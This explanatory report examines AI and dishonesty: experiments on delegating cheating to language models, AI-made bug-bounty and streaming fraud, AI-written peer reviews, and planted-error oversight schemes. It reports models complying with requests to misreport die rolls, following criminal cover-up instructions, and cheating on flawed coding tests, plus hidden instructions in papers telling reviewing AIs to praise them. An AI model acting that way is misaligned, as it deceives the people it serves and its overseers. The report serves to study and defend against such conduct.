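Köbis and colleagues then tested whether a warning would make AI models refuse. They gave four models 55 requests to cheat fully on die rolls. With no warning, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time.

They wrote three warnings:

- a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity
- a specific reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest
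- a prohibition on misreporting die rolls under any circumstances

They placed each warning either in the system instructions, which a developer writes and users don't see, or at the end of the user's request, making six combinations. GPT-4 mostly reported honestly in all six. The three newer models still complied most of the time in five, and stopped only when the prohibition came at the end of the user's request.

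The same combination worked best in the tax task. Other warnings at the end of the request also worked well, except with Llama, but the specific reminder in the system instructions had no measurable effect. Even without warnings, the models complied less often than in the die-roll task. The researchers suggest that the idea of tax evasion made the models more cautious.

In *Tempted to cheat?*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview with two of the researchers, Zoe Rahwan calls the best warning impracticable because a user who wants to cheat won't add a sentence forbidding it. That is true of someone using a general chatbot, but a company that runs its own claims or expenses software can add the sentence automatically, as the researchers did. The harder problem is that every task needs its own prohibition. An insurer with three kinds of claim form could write them in an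 afternoon, but the maker of a general assistant can't foresee everything people will ask it to do.

A prohibition also works only if the model can detect the lie. In the die-roll task, the model was given the true number, but a model that fills in an expense claim from what an employee types cannot check whether a claimed taxi ride took place.

### What newer models do

All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so their compliance rates are weak evidence of how often the models people use now would comply. Nobody appears to have published results from repeating the die-roll or tax tasks with models released in 2026. Two studies of other tasks suggest that the results would vary widely between models.

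*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models by telling them to protect a company's profits in a scenario that involved fraud and violence. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half of the trials, and seven did so every time. The four that resisted included OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The latter had complied with nearly every request to cheat on die rolls, so a model that refuses to help cover up a violent crime may still lie over 25 cents.

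*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models programming tasks that they couldn't complete honestly because the test used to check their work contained a mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120. Nobody had asked the models to cheat, so these results don't show how they would respond to a person who did. The study also found only a weak relationship between how often models said they would take a dishonest shortcut and how often they cheated, though it tested too few models to measure this precisely. An assessor should therefore give a model real requests instead of asking it what it would do.

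### Dishonest advice

An AI can also encourage dishonesty without carrying it out. In *Bad machines corrupt good morals* (2021), Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan distinguished four roles that AI can play in human wrongdoing: role model, adviser, partner and delegate, which is the role the dial and the chatbots played.

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) tested AI as an adviser. They had 1,817 people roll a die in private and report the result. Payment rose from 50p for reporting a 1 to £3 for reporting a 6, and one in ten participants received it. Before rolling, most participants read short advice that encouraged either honesty or lying. People wrote some of the advice, and GPT-J, a small language model trained on the human examples, wrote the rest.

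People became less honest when advised to lie, but advice to be honest didn't make them more honest. AI advice had the same effect as human advice, whether or not people were told which kind they had received. Leib and colleagues suggest that advice to break a rule gives people a welcome justification, which resembles the rationalisation in the fraud triangle. This would explain why advice to be honest had no effect, since people don't need an excuse to tell the truth.

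The experiment shows how dishonest advice can affect people, but not how often AI gives it. The human advisers who wrote the dishonest examples could earn £3 if someone followed their advice, and the researchers kept only texts that were coherent and clearly encouraged lying. A current chatbot might refuse to write such advice, or might write it more persuasively than GPT-J could.

The result also casts doubt on labelling as a remedy. Many governments want chatbots to disclose that they are AI. There are other good reasons for this, but disclosure didn't protect anyone from bad advice here. Explaining the dial didn't reduce cheating in Engelmann and colleagues' experiment either.

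### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

In all these experiments, the AI helped the participant. People may also exploit an AI they are dealing with, like the customer who invents a £49 loss because the insurer's chatbot never asks for receipts. Economists study this with games in which each player can cooperate or take advantage of the other.

Suppose two players each decide whether to share or grab:

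| | The other player shares | The other player grabs |
|---|---|---|
| You share | You get £6 | You get nothing |
| You grab | You get £10 | You get £3 |

Someone who expects the other player to grab has a defensive reason to do the same, because £3 is better than nothing. Someone who expects the other player to share and grabs anyway is exploiting that player for an extra £4. Both make the same move, so researchers also have to ask what each expected the other player to do.

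*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus et al., 2021) tested whether people take advantage of AI. In nine experiments, people played with either a human or an AI. The games included the prisoner's dilemma, which works like the example above, and the trust game, in which one player decides whether to reward another for relying on her. Participants cooperated less with the AI than with humans, even though they expected it to cooperate about as much as a human would. Distrust therefore can't easily explain the difference.

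*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes similar evidence from a review of more than 160 experiments with computer players. The review found that people behave more selfishly towards computers and may learn to exploit them. The paper also mentions two other studies in which people cooperated less with machines than with humans.

The results are hard to interpret morally because a machine has no use for money, so a participant who takes its share may think that nobody has lost anything. The customer with the invented losses doesn't have that excuse. An experiment would better show how people treat a company's chatbot if it told participants exactly who would receive the machine's earnings, such as a small firm or a charity.

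How people treat AI may also differ between countries. A later study by Karpus and other colleagues, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), compared Japan with the United States. Americans exploited cooperative machines more than cooperative people, whereas Japanese participants treated the two much more alike. So a company that tests a chatbot in one country can't assume customers elsewhere will treat it the same way.

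Acting through a machine can also make people fairer. Han and colleagues cite bargaining experiments in which people behaved more fairly when a program they had instructed acted for them, and other experiments in which groups that used such programs were more likely to reach a shared goal. Their explanation is that people who decide in advance are less likely to react emotionally to what others do. In bargaining, the other side can also reject a greedy offer, whereas nobody could respond to a false report of a die roll. AI delegates may therefore do less harm when the other person can respond.

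### Lying to a machine

People may find it easier to lie to a machine than to a person, because a machine won't think badly of them. Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal tested this in *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2022) by having people report coin tosses for money. People cheated more when they reported to a machine, even if it had human features. In a second experiment, dishonest people preferred to use the machine when they could cheat. An insurer that offers both a telephone line and an online form could therefore find more false claims on the form, partly because dishonest customers choose it.

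Whether people know how the machine checks them may matter more. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), participants reported a number that either a human or an algorithm would verify. When they knew the rules for checking, those who cheated exaggerated by similar amounts to both, and the median lie was 2 points above the truth. The median rose to 4 points when they didn't know the rules.

This is surprising, because companies often keep their fraud checks secret to make cheating riskier. Secrecy could still be useful against professional fraudsters, who would search published rules for gaps. The experiment suggests only that secrecy may not make ordinary people more careful.

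### Cars that always stop

Self-driving cars could give people a reason to exploit machines every day. Suppose a pedestrian would pay 5p to avoid waiting for a car to pass, and being hit would cost her the equivalent of £1 million. If one driver in a million fails to stop, stepping out has an expected cost of £1, so she waits. If a cautious self-driving car fails to stop only once in 100 million times, the expected cost falls to 1p, so she steps out and delays the passengers.

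In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball uses a formal model to argue that people may exploit self-driving cars. Karpus and colleagues give the same warning, but they infer it from games played for money, not from observing traffic.

An early field study found little sign that people take advantage of self-driving cars. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat and watched 67 people encounter the apparently empty car. They mostly dealt with it smoothly, except when it moved into the crossing just as they were about to cross. But these people had met the car only once and could not know how cautious it was. Residents are more likely to exploit such cars after months of seeing them always give way.

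To test whether pedestrians take advantage of self-driving taxis, researchers could film the same crossings before and after a taxi service arrives, and count how often people step out in front of the taxis and in front of ordinary cars. They would have to compare vehicles at similar speeds and distances, since people may step out in front of the taxis more often simply because the taxis approach more slowly.

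### Testing a real interface

An employer can use the design of these experiments. Suppose a company wants to add an AI assistant to its expenses software, with a button marked "maximise my claim". It could assign volunteers at random to different versions, give each of them the records of an invented business trip, and pay a bonus based on the amount they claim. Because the company knows the true cost of the trip, it can measure every exaggeration.

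| Version | Compare with | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A. The employee enters each item separately | – | – |
| B. The employee enters everything on one form | A | Whether deciding only once makes cheating easier |
| C. The AI fills in the form from exact instructions | B | Whether handing the task over matters |
| D. The AI fills in the form after the employee presses "maximise my claim" | C | Whether a vague goal matters |
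| E. The same AI, with the button marked "claim what I am owed" | D | Whether the wording matters |
| F. A human assistant receives the request "maximise my claim" | D | Whether it matters that the assistant is an AI |

The company should record how many pounds each person overclaims, because counting dishonest settings favours whichever version has fewer of them. It should also record underclaiming, since stern wording may discourage people from claiming money they are owed.

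The test needs large groups. If 10% of claims are false with one version and 7% with another, the company needs about 1,350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller company could test only the two versions it is seriously considering.

The company can test the AI with far fewer people. It could collect 200 dishonest requests from the volunteers, send them to the model, and count how many the model carries out in full, in part or not at all. If the model refuses all 200, its true compliance rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The company would also need to send honest requests, to check that the model doesn't refuse those too, and repeat the test whenever the seller updates the model.

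Before using the new software for real claims, the company could roll it out to randomly chosen departments first and have someone check a random sample of receipts from every department. The log of what people asked the AI would be less useful than it seems because, as Rahwan points out, it can show that someone asked the AI to maximise her profit, but not whether she meant it innocently.

Volunteers with an invented trip also risk very little, as did nearly everyone in these experiments. A false claim at a real company might be worth £200 and could get an employee fired. A larger gain makes cheating more tempting, but it also makes it harder for her to think of herself as honest and gives her more to fear from an audit. Plausible deniability may then matter more to her, because she would need an excuse that convinces both her manager and herself. Nobody has yet varied the stakes and the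 interface together, so we don't know whether a vague button would matter more or less when the stakes are higher.

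## Protecting bounties, royalties, peer review and refunds from cheap AI-made claims

Software projects pay strangers for reports of security flaws, streaming services pay them when their tracks are played, and shops refund them for goods that look broken in a photograph. A stranger who sends a false claim to an organisation he will never deal with again may risk only the time it took to write, whereas an employee who invents a taxi ride risks her job. Judging strangers' claims used to be manageable, partly because making a convincing one took work. AI has removed much of that work, but the organisation still has to judge each claim.

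### What a claim is worth to its sender

Suppose a software company pays a £500 bounty for each report of a genuine security flaw, and a careless sender's reports each have a 0.5% chance of acceptance. Each report earns him £2.50 on average. If it takes £40 of labour to write, he won't bother. If an AI writes it for 50p, he makes an average profit of £2 and has a reason to send hundreds. Using the AI lowers the chance of acceptance he needs to break even from 8% to 0.1%.

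If a company spends £20 reviewing each report and accepts one in 200, it spends £4,000 on reviews for every report it accepts, plus the bounty. The sender spends £100 on those 200 reports.

The company could ask for a deposit and keep it when it rejects a report. The deposit that removes the sender's profit is:

(chance of acceptance × payment − cost of making the claim) ÷ chance of rejection

In this example, that is £2.00 ÷ 0.995, or just over £2. An honest reporter whose reports are accepted 60% of the time would lose an average of about 80p per report, which is trivial compared with her expected bounty of £300.

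But the sender decides based on how likely he thinks a report is to succeed. If he overtrusts the AI and thinks 5% of its reports will succeed, he expects £25 from each, and the deposit would have to be about £26 to deter him. The honest reporter would then lose about £10 a report.

### The curl bug bounty

Curl is a free program for transferring data, built into phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. From April 2019, the project paid for reports of security flaws through HackerOne, a platform that runs such schemes. Awards ranged from roughly $500 for a minor flaw to almost $5,000 for a serious one, according to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*. By January 2026, the scheme had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws.

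For years, more than 15% of reports were genuine. Stenberg (2025) gave figures for the decline in his *Daniel's week* email of November 28. He counted worthless AI-made reports, which he calls "slop", conservatively.

| | Reports | Slop | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 86 | 6 | almost 13% |
| 2025, to 28 November | 140 | 28 | below 6% |

By these figures, the project confirmed about 11 flaws in 2024 and no more than eight in 2025, despite receiving many more reports in 2025. Even without obvious slop, the confirmed share would have fallen from about 14% to about 7%. Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of the other reporters too.

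Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report to curl took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. When only one report in twenty was genuine, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for each real flaw, and some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

The curl project stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". At the same time, it moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It disliked GitHub's reporting system and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without payments.

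| 2026 | What Stenberg reported |
|---|---|
| February | Far fewer reports, some of them still slop |
| Mid-March | Plenty of reports, with perhaps less slop |
| April | About twice the 2025 rate, with 15–16% confirmed and slop no longer a problem |
| May | More than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate |
| October | Hundreds of reports in recent months, all made with some help from AI |

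### Whether ending the payments worked

Reports fell just after the payments ended, but Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, noted that the move to GitHub might have been partly responsible. curl's return to HackerOne makes the two causes easier to separate. Reports soon reached record numbers without payment, so money wasn't necessary to attract them.

The improvement in quality is harder to explain, but better AI tools are the simplest explanation because reports improved in so many places. When someone asked Stenberg, who posts as bagder, what he had changed, he replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Stenberg (2026) wrote in his *Daniel's week* email of April 11 that more than twenty other open-source projects had told him they were also getting more reports of decent quality. The improvement also fits the theory that people who were only after money left, but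 HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* describes an improving ratio of useful reports to noise across a platform where many schemes still pay. HackerOne has an interest in reporting an improvement, however, and it had tightened its own rules.

Money doesn't fully explain the earlier surge in reports either. In the year before the scheme closed, reports to curl rose sharply, according to HackerOne's figures, while reports to other projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Rails, mostly stayed flat or fell slightly. Stenberg still suspected that money was a large part of the reason, but he couldn't say why curl had suffered more.

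Curl's experience is therefore weak evidence that ending payments reduces bad reports. The loss of payment may have driven some people away, but better tools may also have improved the reports of those who stayed.

A fairer test would use projects that stopped paying for reasons unrelated to the reports they received. Researchers could compare the monthly number of rejected reports at these projects with the number at projects that kept paying. Node.js is a possible candidate because it stopped paying when its outside funder, the Internet Bug Bounty, paused, as Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains. But Node.js had also restricted who could submit reports a few weeks earlier, so researchers would need to find other projects where only the payment changed.

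### Too many true reports

Better reports reduced the work for each real flaw but increased the total work. By Stenberg's estimate of the time per report, two reports a week in mid-2025 took at least three hours, while seven a week in May 2026 would have taken at least ten hours. Requiring a deposit wouldn't reduce this workload much, because people with genuine findings would get their money back.

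The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, and Stenberg said this was possibly their best decision in a long while. Since 26 October, they have asked people to report minor flaws in public, where others can help assess and fix them. Public reporting gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws. The project has also become stricter about which bugs count as vulnerabilities.

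Claims can overwhelm the people who judge them even when the sender is honest and mostly right. In November, an automated Anthropic service that curl had asked to join sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five as minor vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one would have introduced the flaw it described. Anthropic presumably wasn't after a bounty, since there was none.

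### Fake listeners for AI-made songs

Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay royalties by dividing a pool of money according to each artist's share of all plays. Suppose the pool is £1 million and there are 100 million plays. If a fraudster uses bots to add two million plays of his own songs, he collects about £19,600, and the other artists' combined royalties fall by that amount. The service pays out £1 million either way, so it loses less from the fraud than the musicians do, but only the service can see which accounts are fake.

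The French service Deezer publishes the most detailed figures. The ones below come from Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*, Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* and Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026).

| | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of uploads | Share of all plays |
|---|---|---|---|
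| Later in 2025 | over 30,000 | 28% | about 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% |

Deezer classed up to 85% of plays of AI tracks in 2025 as fraudulent, compared with 8% of plays across its whole catalogue. It doesn't pay royalties on the fraudulent plays.

Although 85% of plays of AI tracks were fake, most fake plays on Deezer were probably of other music. If AI tracks had 3% of all plays, their fake plays would be about 2.6% of the total, or a third of all the fraud Deezer found. If they had 1% of plays, they would account for about a tenth of the fraud.

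Deezer also stopped recommending AI tracks, partly to see how many people would seek them out, according to Michigan Public (2025). This reduces genuine plays, which raises the fraudulent share. For example, if AI tracks get 85 fake plays and 15 genuine ones, the fraudulent share is 85%. If recommendations had brought another 85 genuine plays, it would be 46%. Deezer also has an interest in high numbers because it licenses its detection technology to other companies (Music Business Worldwide, *60,000 AI tracks hit Deezer daily*).

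In September 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged a musician, Michael Smith, with using bots to collect more than $10 million in royalties. According to the indictment, he calculated in 2017 that 1,040 accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day, would produce 661,440 plays. At half a cent each, they would earn $3,307 a day, or $1.2 million a year.

That many plays of one song would look suspicious, but spread over 10,000 songs they come to only 66 plays each. According to the indictment, Smith later obtained hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. AI mainly made the fraud harder to notice, since the bots and their accounts produced the plays.

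### Reviewers who hand the paper to an AI

Scientists rarely earn money for reviewing each other's papers, but large AI conferences require many authors to review papers if they want their own considered. A review is in effect a claim to have read the paper. An AI can write one in a minute, but an organiser has to read the paper to judge the review properly.

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that language models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. The method uses word frequencies across thousands of reviews, so it can't identify which reviewers used them. In late 2025, Pangram Labs, which sells AI detection, classified about 21% of 75,800 reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference as entirely AI-written.

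A small error rate hardly affects such an estimate but matters a great deal to the people wrongly accused. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written reviews and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If it flags 21% of these reviews, the true AI-written share is about 22%, but almost 600 of the flagged reviews would have been written honestly.

The organisers of another conference, ICML 2026, made false accusations very unlikely by hiding instructions in the papers that told any language model to include particular phrases in its review. They rejected 497 papers linked to reviewers who had agreed not to use such models but whose reviews contained the phrases. This method catches only reviewers who give the whole file to an AI and don't remove the phrases, so it can't measure how many break the rule more carefully.

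Authors have used the same trick for their own benefit. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions, such as to give only a positive review, in 17 papers from 14 institutions. One author defended this as a way to counter lazy reviewers. But a harmless phrase is enough for a trap, and an order to praise the paper helps its author whenever it works. The organisers of ICML 2025 called such orders scientific misconduct.

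### Paid survey answers and faked damage

Online survey workers usually get paid unless a researcher has a reason to reject their answers. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33–46% of workers had used a language model to summarise medical abstracts, but they studied only 44 people. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, found that 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific admitted using such tools to answer open-ended questions. Others may have hidden their use, but the 34% also includes people who only wanted help with wording.

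Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch careless respondents. The AI cost about five cents per survey, while people are typically paid $1.50 to complete one. This is evidence that people could cheat this way, but it doesn't measure how many do.

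A deposit works badly here because researchers reject so few false answers. If they caught 5% of them, they would have to charge a $27.50 deposit on a job that pays $1.50 to remove the profit. The £2 deposit worked for the bounty only because the company rejected 199 of every 200 careless reports.

Faked evidence for refunds and insurance claims has the same problem, and there is little good data on it. Allianz UK reported a 300% rise in claims with doctored images, documents or videos between 2021–22 and 2022–23. Allianz doesn't sell detection tools, but the percentage alone could mean a rise from 10 cases to 40 or from 1,000 to 4,000. Ordinary editing apps can also produce such images, so the rise is weak evidence about AI. An insurer at least knows who its customers are, and although AI makes evidence easier to fake, someone caught lying may still lose their cover or face prosecution.

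### Who pays for each defence

Every defence also imposes a cost on honest people, and the costs fall on different groups.

| Defence | Who among honest people bears the cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | People with little money, or no easy way to pay from abroad | Senders overestimate their chances, or few false claims are caught |
| Identity check | People who need or prefer to stay anonymous | Senders borrow or buy identities |
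| Reputation requirement | Newcomers | Established users start sending rubbish |
| Limit on submissions | People with many genuine claims | Senders can open new accounts |
| No payment | Skilled people who relied on the income | Senders want recognition, or believe they are helping |
| Rejecting AI-made claims | People who used AI well, or whom a detector wrongly flags | AI text escapes detection |

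The honest reporter in the earlier example would lose 80p a report with a £2 deposit, but £300 if the company stopped paying. Stenberg still preferred to end the payments, arguing that collecting money internationally would create work and disputes, and that a fee would deter some people with genuine findings. Those are good reasons for a small volunteer project, but a company that already takes card payments could manage a deposit more easily.

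Reputation scores did little for curl, because a new user with a bad score could open another account. Node.js went further and required a minimum score. Since February 2026, researchers without a score have had to contact the team directly instead of submitting through HackerOne, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*. This puts the burden on newcomers, and most of curl's reports come from people who are reporting to it for the first time.

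A submission limit works best with an identity check. A careless sender who earns £2 a report could make £2,000 a month from 1,000 reports, but only £10 under a limit of five a month. Few honest reporters find more than five flaws a month, and the company could raise the limit for those who do. Without an identity check, the careless sender could get around the limit by opening 200 accounts. HackerOne now requires people to verify their identity before they submit to schemes that pay.

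If curl rejected every report made with AI, it would miss serious flaws. An Anthropic employee reported its most serious flaw since 2023 in September 2026, after using the company's scanner. The cloud software company Nextcloud has suspended its bounty payments and accepts AI-assisted reports only if the sender has checked the problem by hand and can prove it with screenshots, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. But screenshots are easy to fake. A small program that triggers the flaw is better proof, because the maintainers can run it themselves.

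Organisations can also reduce the work of checking submissions. Curl has had much less trouble with AI-written changes to its code than with AI-written reports, because about 200 automated tests run on each change before anyone needs to read it. A bad change therefore takes almost none of the maintainers' time unless it passes. No comparable test exists for a survey answer or a photograph of a dented car, so researchers and insurers still need people to check some of them.

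## Choosing a remedy and trying it out

Before an employer tries to get people to check AI output, it should find out why they don't. A bonus for catching errors won't help a reviewer who can't open the documents, and an hour set aside for checking won't help much if her manager still ranks her by how many files she closes.

| Fault | Likely sign | What to change | How the change can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
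| Checking costs too much | Reviewers check when the evidence is one click away, but not when they have to search for it | Link each statement to its source, or pay for the time | Reviewers look only at what the link shows |
| An error costs the checker too little | Reviewers skip even quick checks, and nothing happens to them when a mistake comes to light | Reward them for catching errors | Reviewers reject good advice to be safe |
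| Nobody can see the check | Checked and unchecked files look identical in the records | Plant known errors, or reread a random sample | Reviewers learn which files are tests |
| A target rewards the wrong thing | Behaviour changes near the quota or the deadline | Lower the target or drop it | People game whatever replaces it |

The claims reviewer's job has the first three faults, so fixing one of them may achieve little. None of these remedies corrects overtrust, so the employer should also tell reviewers the true error rate. Outsiders who use AI to make false claims call for different remedies, such as deposits.

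### Paying people to find planted errors

Yin and colleagues designed sentinel items for cases where nobody can see whether a worker checks. Each task has a small chance, ρ (rho), of being a sentinel item, on which the software deliberately shows a wrong AI answer. A worker who corrects it earns a bonus, b. She knows ρ and b, but not which tasks are tests. If she can only check fully or not at all, checking pays when:

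ρ × chance of catching the error × b > checking cost

Suppose she values the effort of a check at 50p, each check catches 80% of errors, and 5% of tasks are sentinel items. The bonus must be more than £0.50 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8) = £12.50. At about that level, checking everything earns her an average of 50p a task, which just covers her effort. The AI's natural error rate doesn't enter the calculation, so the same bonus works whether that rate is 10% or 0.1%.

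Spot checks on ordinary tasks don't have this advantage. If the employer audited 5% of ordinary answers and paid for each correct one, the payment would have to be £1,250 at a 1% error rate, and a worker who never checked would still collect almost all of the money, whereas with sentinel items she would collect nothing.

In the full model, the worker can also choose how hard to check. She increases her effort, e, until a little more would cost her as much as it adds to her expected reward:

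ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here μ(b) is what the bonus is worth to her, q′(e) is how much a little more effort raises her chance of catching an error, and c′(e) is how much of a burden that extra effort is to her. An employer that plants half as many errors therefore needs a bonus worth twice as much to her to get the same effort.

The scheme can still cost more than it saves. Suppose the earlier firm, which loses £100 on every wrong answer, uses an AI that is wrong 1% of the time. Without checks, it loses £1 a case. With sentinel items, it pays about 53p in bonuses per real case and loses another 20p to missed errors, so it saves 27p. There are 19 real cases for each sentinel item, so the firm gains only if it can prepare each item for less than about £5. Once the error rate falls below about 0.7%, the bonuses alone cost more than the checks save. Workers would keep checking even then, so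 the firm has to notice when to end the scheme.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme with simulated workers on real data, including an opinion survey and protein measurements. For the same statistical precision, the scheme cost about 80% less than the alternatives on the survey and 70% less on the proteins. It still did better when the workers responded to the bonus only a quarter to three-quarters as strongly as the employer expected. These simulations show how much the scheme could save if people respond to the bonus, but they don't test whether people do respond.

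### When planted errors go wrong

If workers can pick out every sentinel item before making any effort, they have no reason to check the rest. Recognizing only some of them does less damage. A worker who thinks an ordinary-looking task has a 4% chance of being a test, instead of 5%, will still check if the bonus is above £15.63.

Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make the test items. An employer can alter the AI's answers to create as many items as it wants, but the errors may not resemble the AI's own. The employer can also reuse past AI mistakes that people have corrected. These look natural, but there may be few of them, and an updated AI may no longer make the same kind.

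They argue that a worker generally has to check the answer to recognise a well-made test item, and checking is what the employer wants. This is convincing for one worker who sees each item once, but less so for a team that shares notes or an insurer whose test files all carry last year's dates.

A planted error can also harm someone. If the software changes "pay" to "refuse" on a live claim and the reviewer accepts the change, a customer loses money he is owed. Planting errors in copies of closed claims is safer, if the software discards the reviewer's decisions and keeps the copies out of the payment system and the official statistics.

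### What airports have learned

Airport security has long used a similar method called threat image projection, which adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was a test image. If it was, she inspects the bag again without it. The EU requires extra training for screeners who detect too few of these images, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their results.

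Airports do this partly because people often miss things they rarely see. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies this to AI output and adds that even motivated reviewers can check only a limited amount. A check that catches 80% of errors when they are common may catch a smaller share when they are rare, so the earlier calculations may be too optimistic about highly accurate AI.

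The best evidence that screeners who spot more projected threat images also spot more real threats comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). They compared results from about 1.2 million projected images, seen by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners passed 79% of the covert tests by finding the item. Screeners whose detection rate for projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing, which would raise a 79% chance to roughly 85%.

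But judging an individual takes many tests. About 100 images per screener were enough for a rough comparison in the early years. For decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a stricter standard, which required an average of 214 images. A claims reviewer who decides 30 files a day, 5% of them tests, would need about seven months to see that many. During that time, her employer could pay her a bonus for each error she catches, but it wouldn't have enough evidence to discipline her for those she misses.

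Detection rates for projected images also rose during the four years. The screeners may have improved or become familiar with the images, and the data can't distinguish between the two. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

Many of the projected images also look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic in some way, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse. They judged 65% unrealistic when the threat was projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag. Unrealistic threats are generally easier to spot, so a screener's score probably overstates how many real ones she would find. An insurer that planted only absurd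 errors would have the same problem.

None of these airport studies compared screeners who saw projected threats with screeners who didn't. They support using planted errors to measure checking, but they don't show that the errors or the rewards make anyone check harder.

Laboratory experiments come closer to testing this. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters among similar ones. Adding trials with a planted letter raised the share of letters they found in ordinary trials, from 68% to 76% in one experiment. The students received course credit and no bonus for accuracy, so planting can improve attention without extra pay. But when students searched for two letters and the researchers planted only one, the students got no better at finding the other. An insurer that plants only wrong amounts may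 therefore not help its reviewers spot a missed policy exclusion.

Planting errors can also make people report errors that aren't there. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, fake targets in a simulated screening task helped participants find more targets, but in one experiment false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. Participants had become more willing to report a target but no better at telling when one was present. A claims reviewer who sees many planted errors could start to reject good recommendations.

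### Making checks cheaper

If checking costs too much, the employer can lower the cost instead of raising the reward. Suppose a link to the relevant policy clause cuts the cost of a check from 50p to 10p. If the error rate is 1% and a check catches 80% of errors, checking is then worthwhile for a reviewer who would lose more than £12.50 from a missed error, down from £62.50. But a link to one clause doesn't reveal an exclusion elsewhere in the policy. If the quick check catches only 40% of errors, the threshold rises to £25 and she misses more errors.

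Explanations help under similar conditions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. It also cites evidence that explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong answers. Sources can do the same if people treat their presence as proof, and *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that clickable sources affect how much people trust AI. An employer should therefore measure how often reviewers open the sources and whether they catch more errors, rather than how much reviewers like having sources.

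Another approach, which researchers call cognitive forcing, is to interrupt automatic acceptance of the AI's advice, for example by making people record their own decision before they see the AI's. According to *AI Watchdog*, such methods have reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have. But in an experiment where 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three such methods failed, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

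*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the methods that reduced overreliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. Forcing people to think also takes time. Deciding first would add the full ten minutes to each of the claims reviewer's files, and if nobody paid her for that time, she could enter "pay" every time and wait for the recommendation. Requiring a first decision on a random tenth of files would reduce the average to one extra minute a file, as long as she couldn't tell in advance which files had a recommendation waiting.

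A shorter interruption may be enough when people trust the AI a great deal. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people whose trust was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds between seeing the AI's advice and making their final decision. They relied on the advice more appropriately and made more accurate decisions. Pausing on 50 files a day would add about eight minutes to a reviewer's work. But reviewers at work could avoid the pause by reporting lower trust if the software relied on their own ratings. The pause is also too short for them to read a claim that takes ten minutes.

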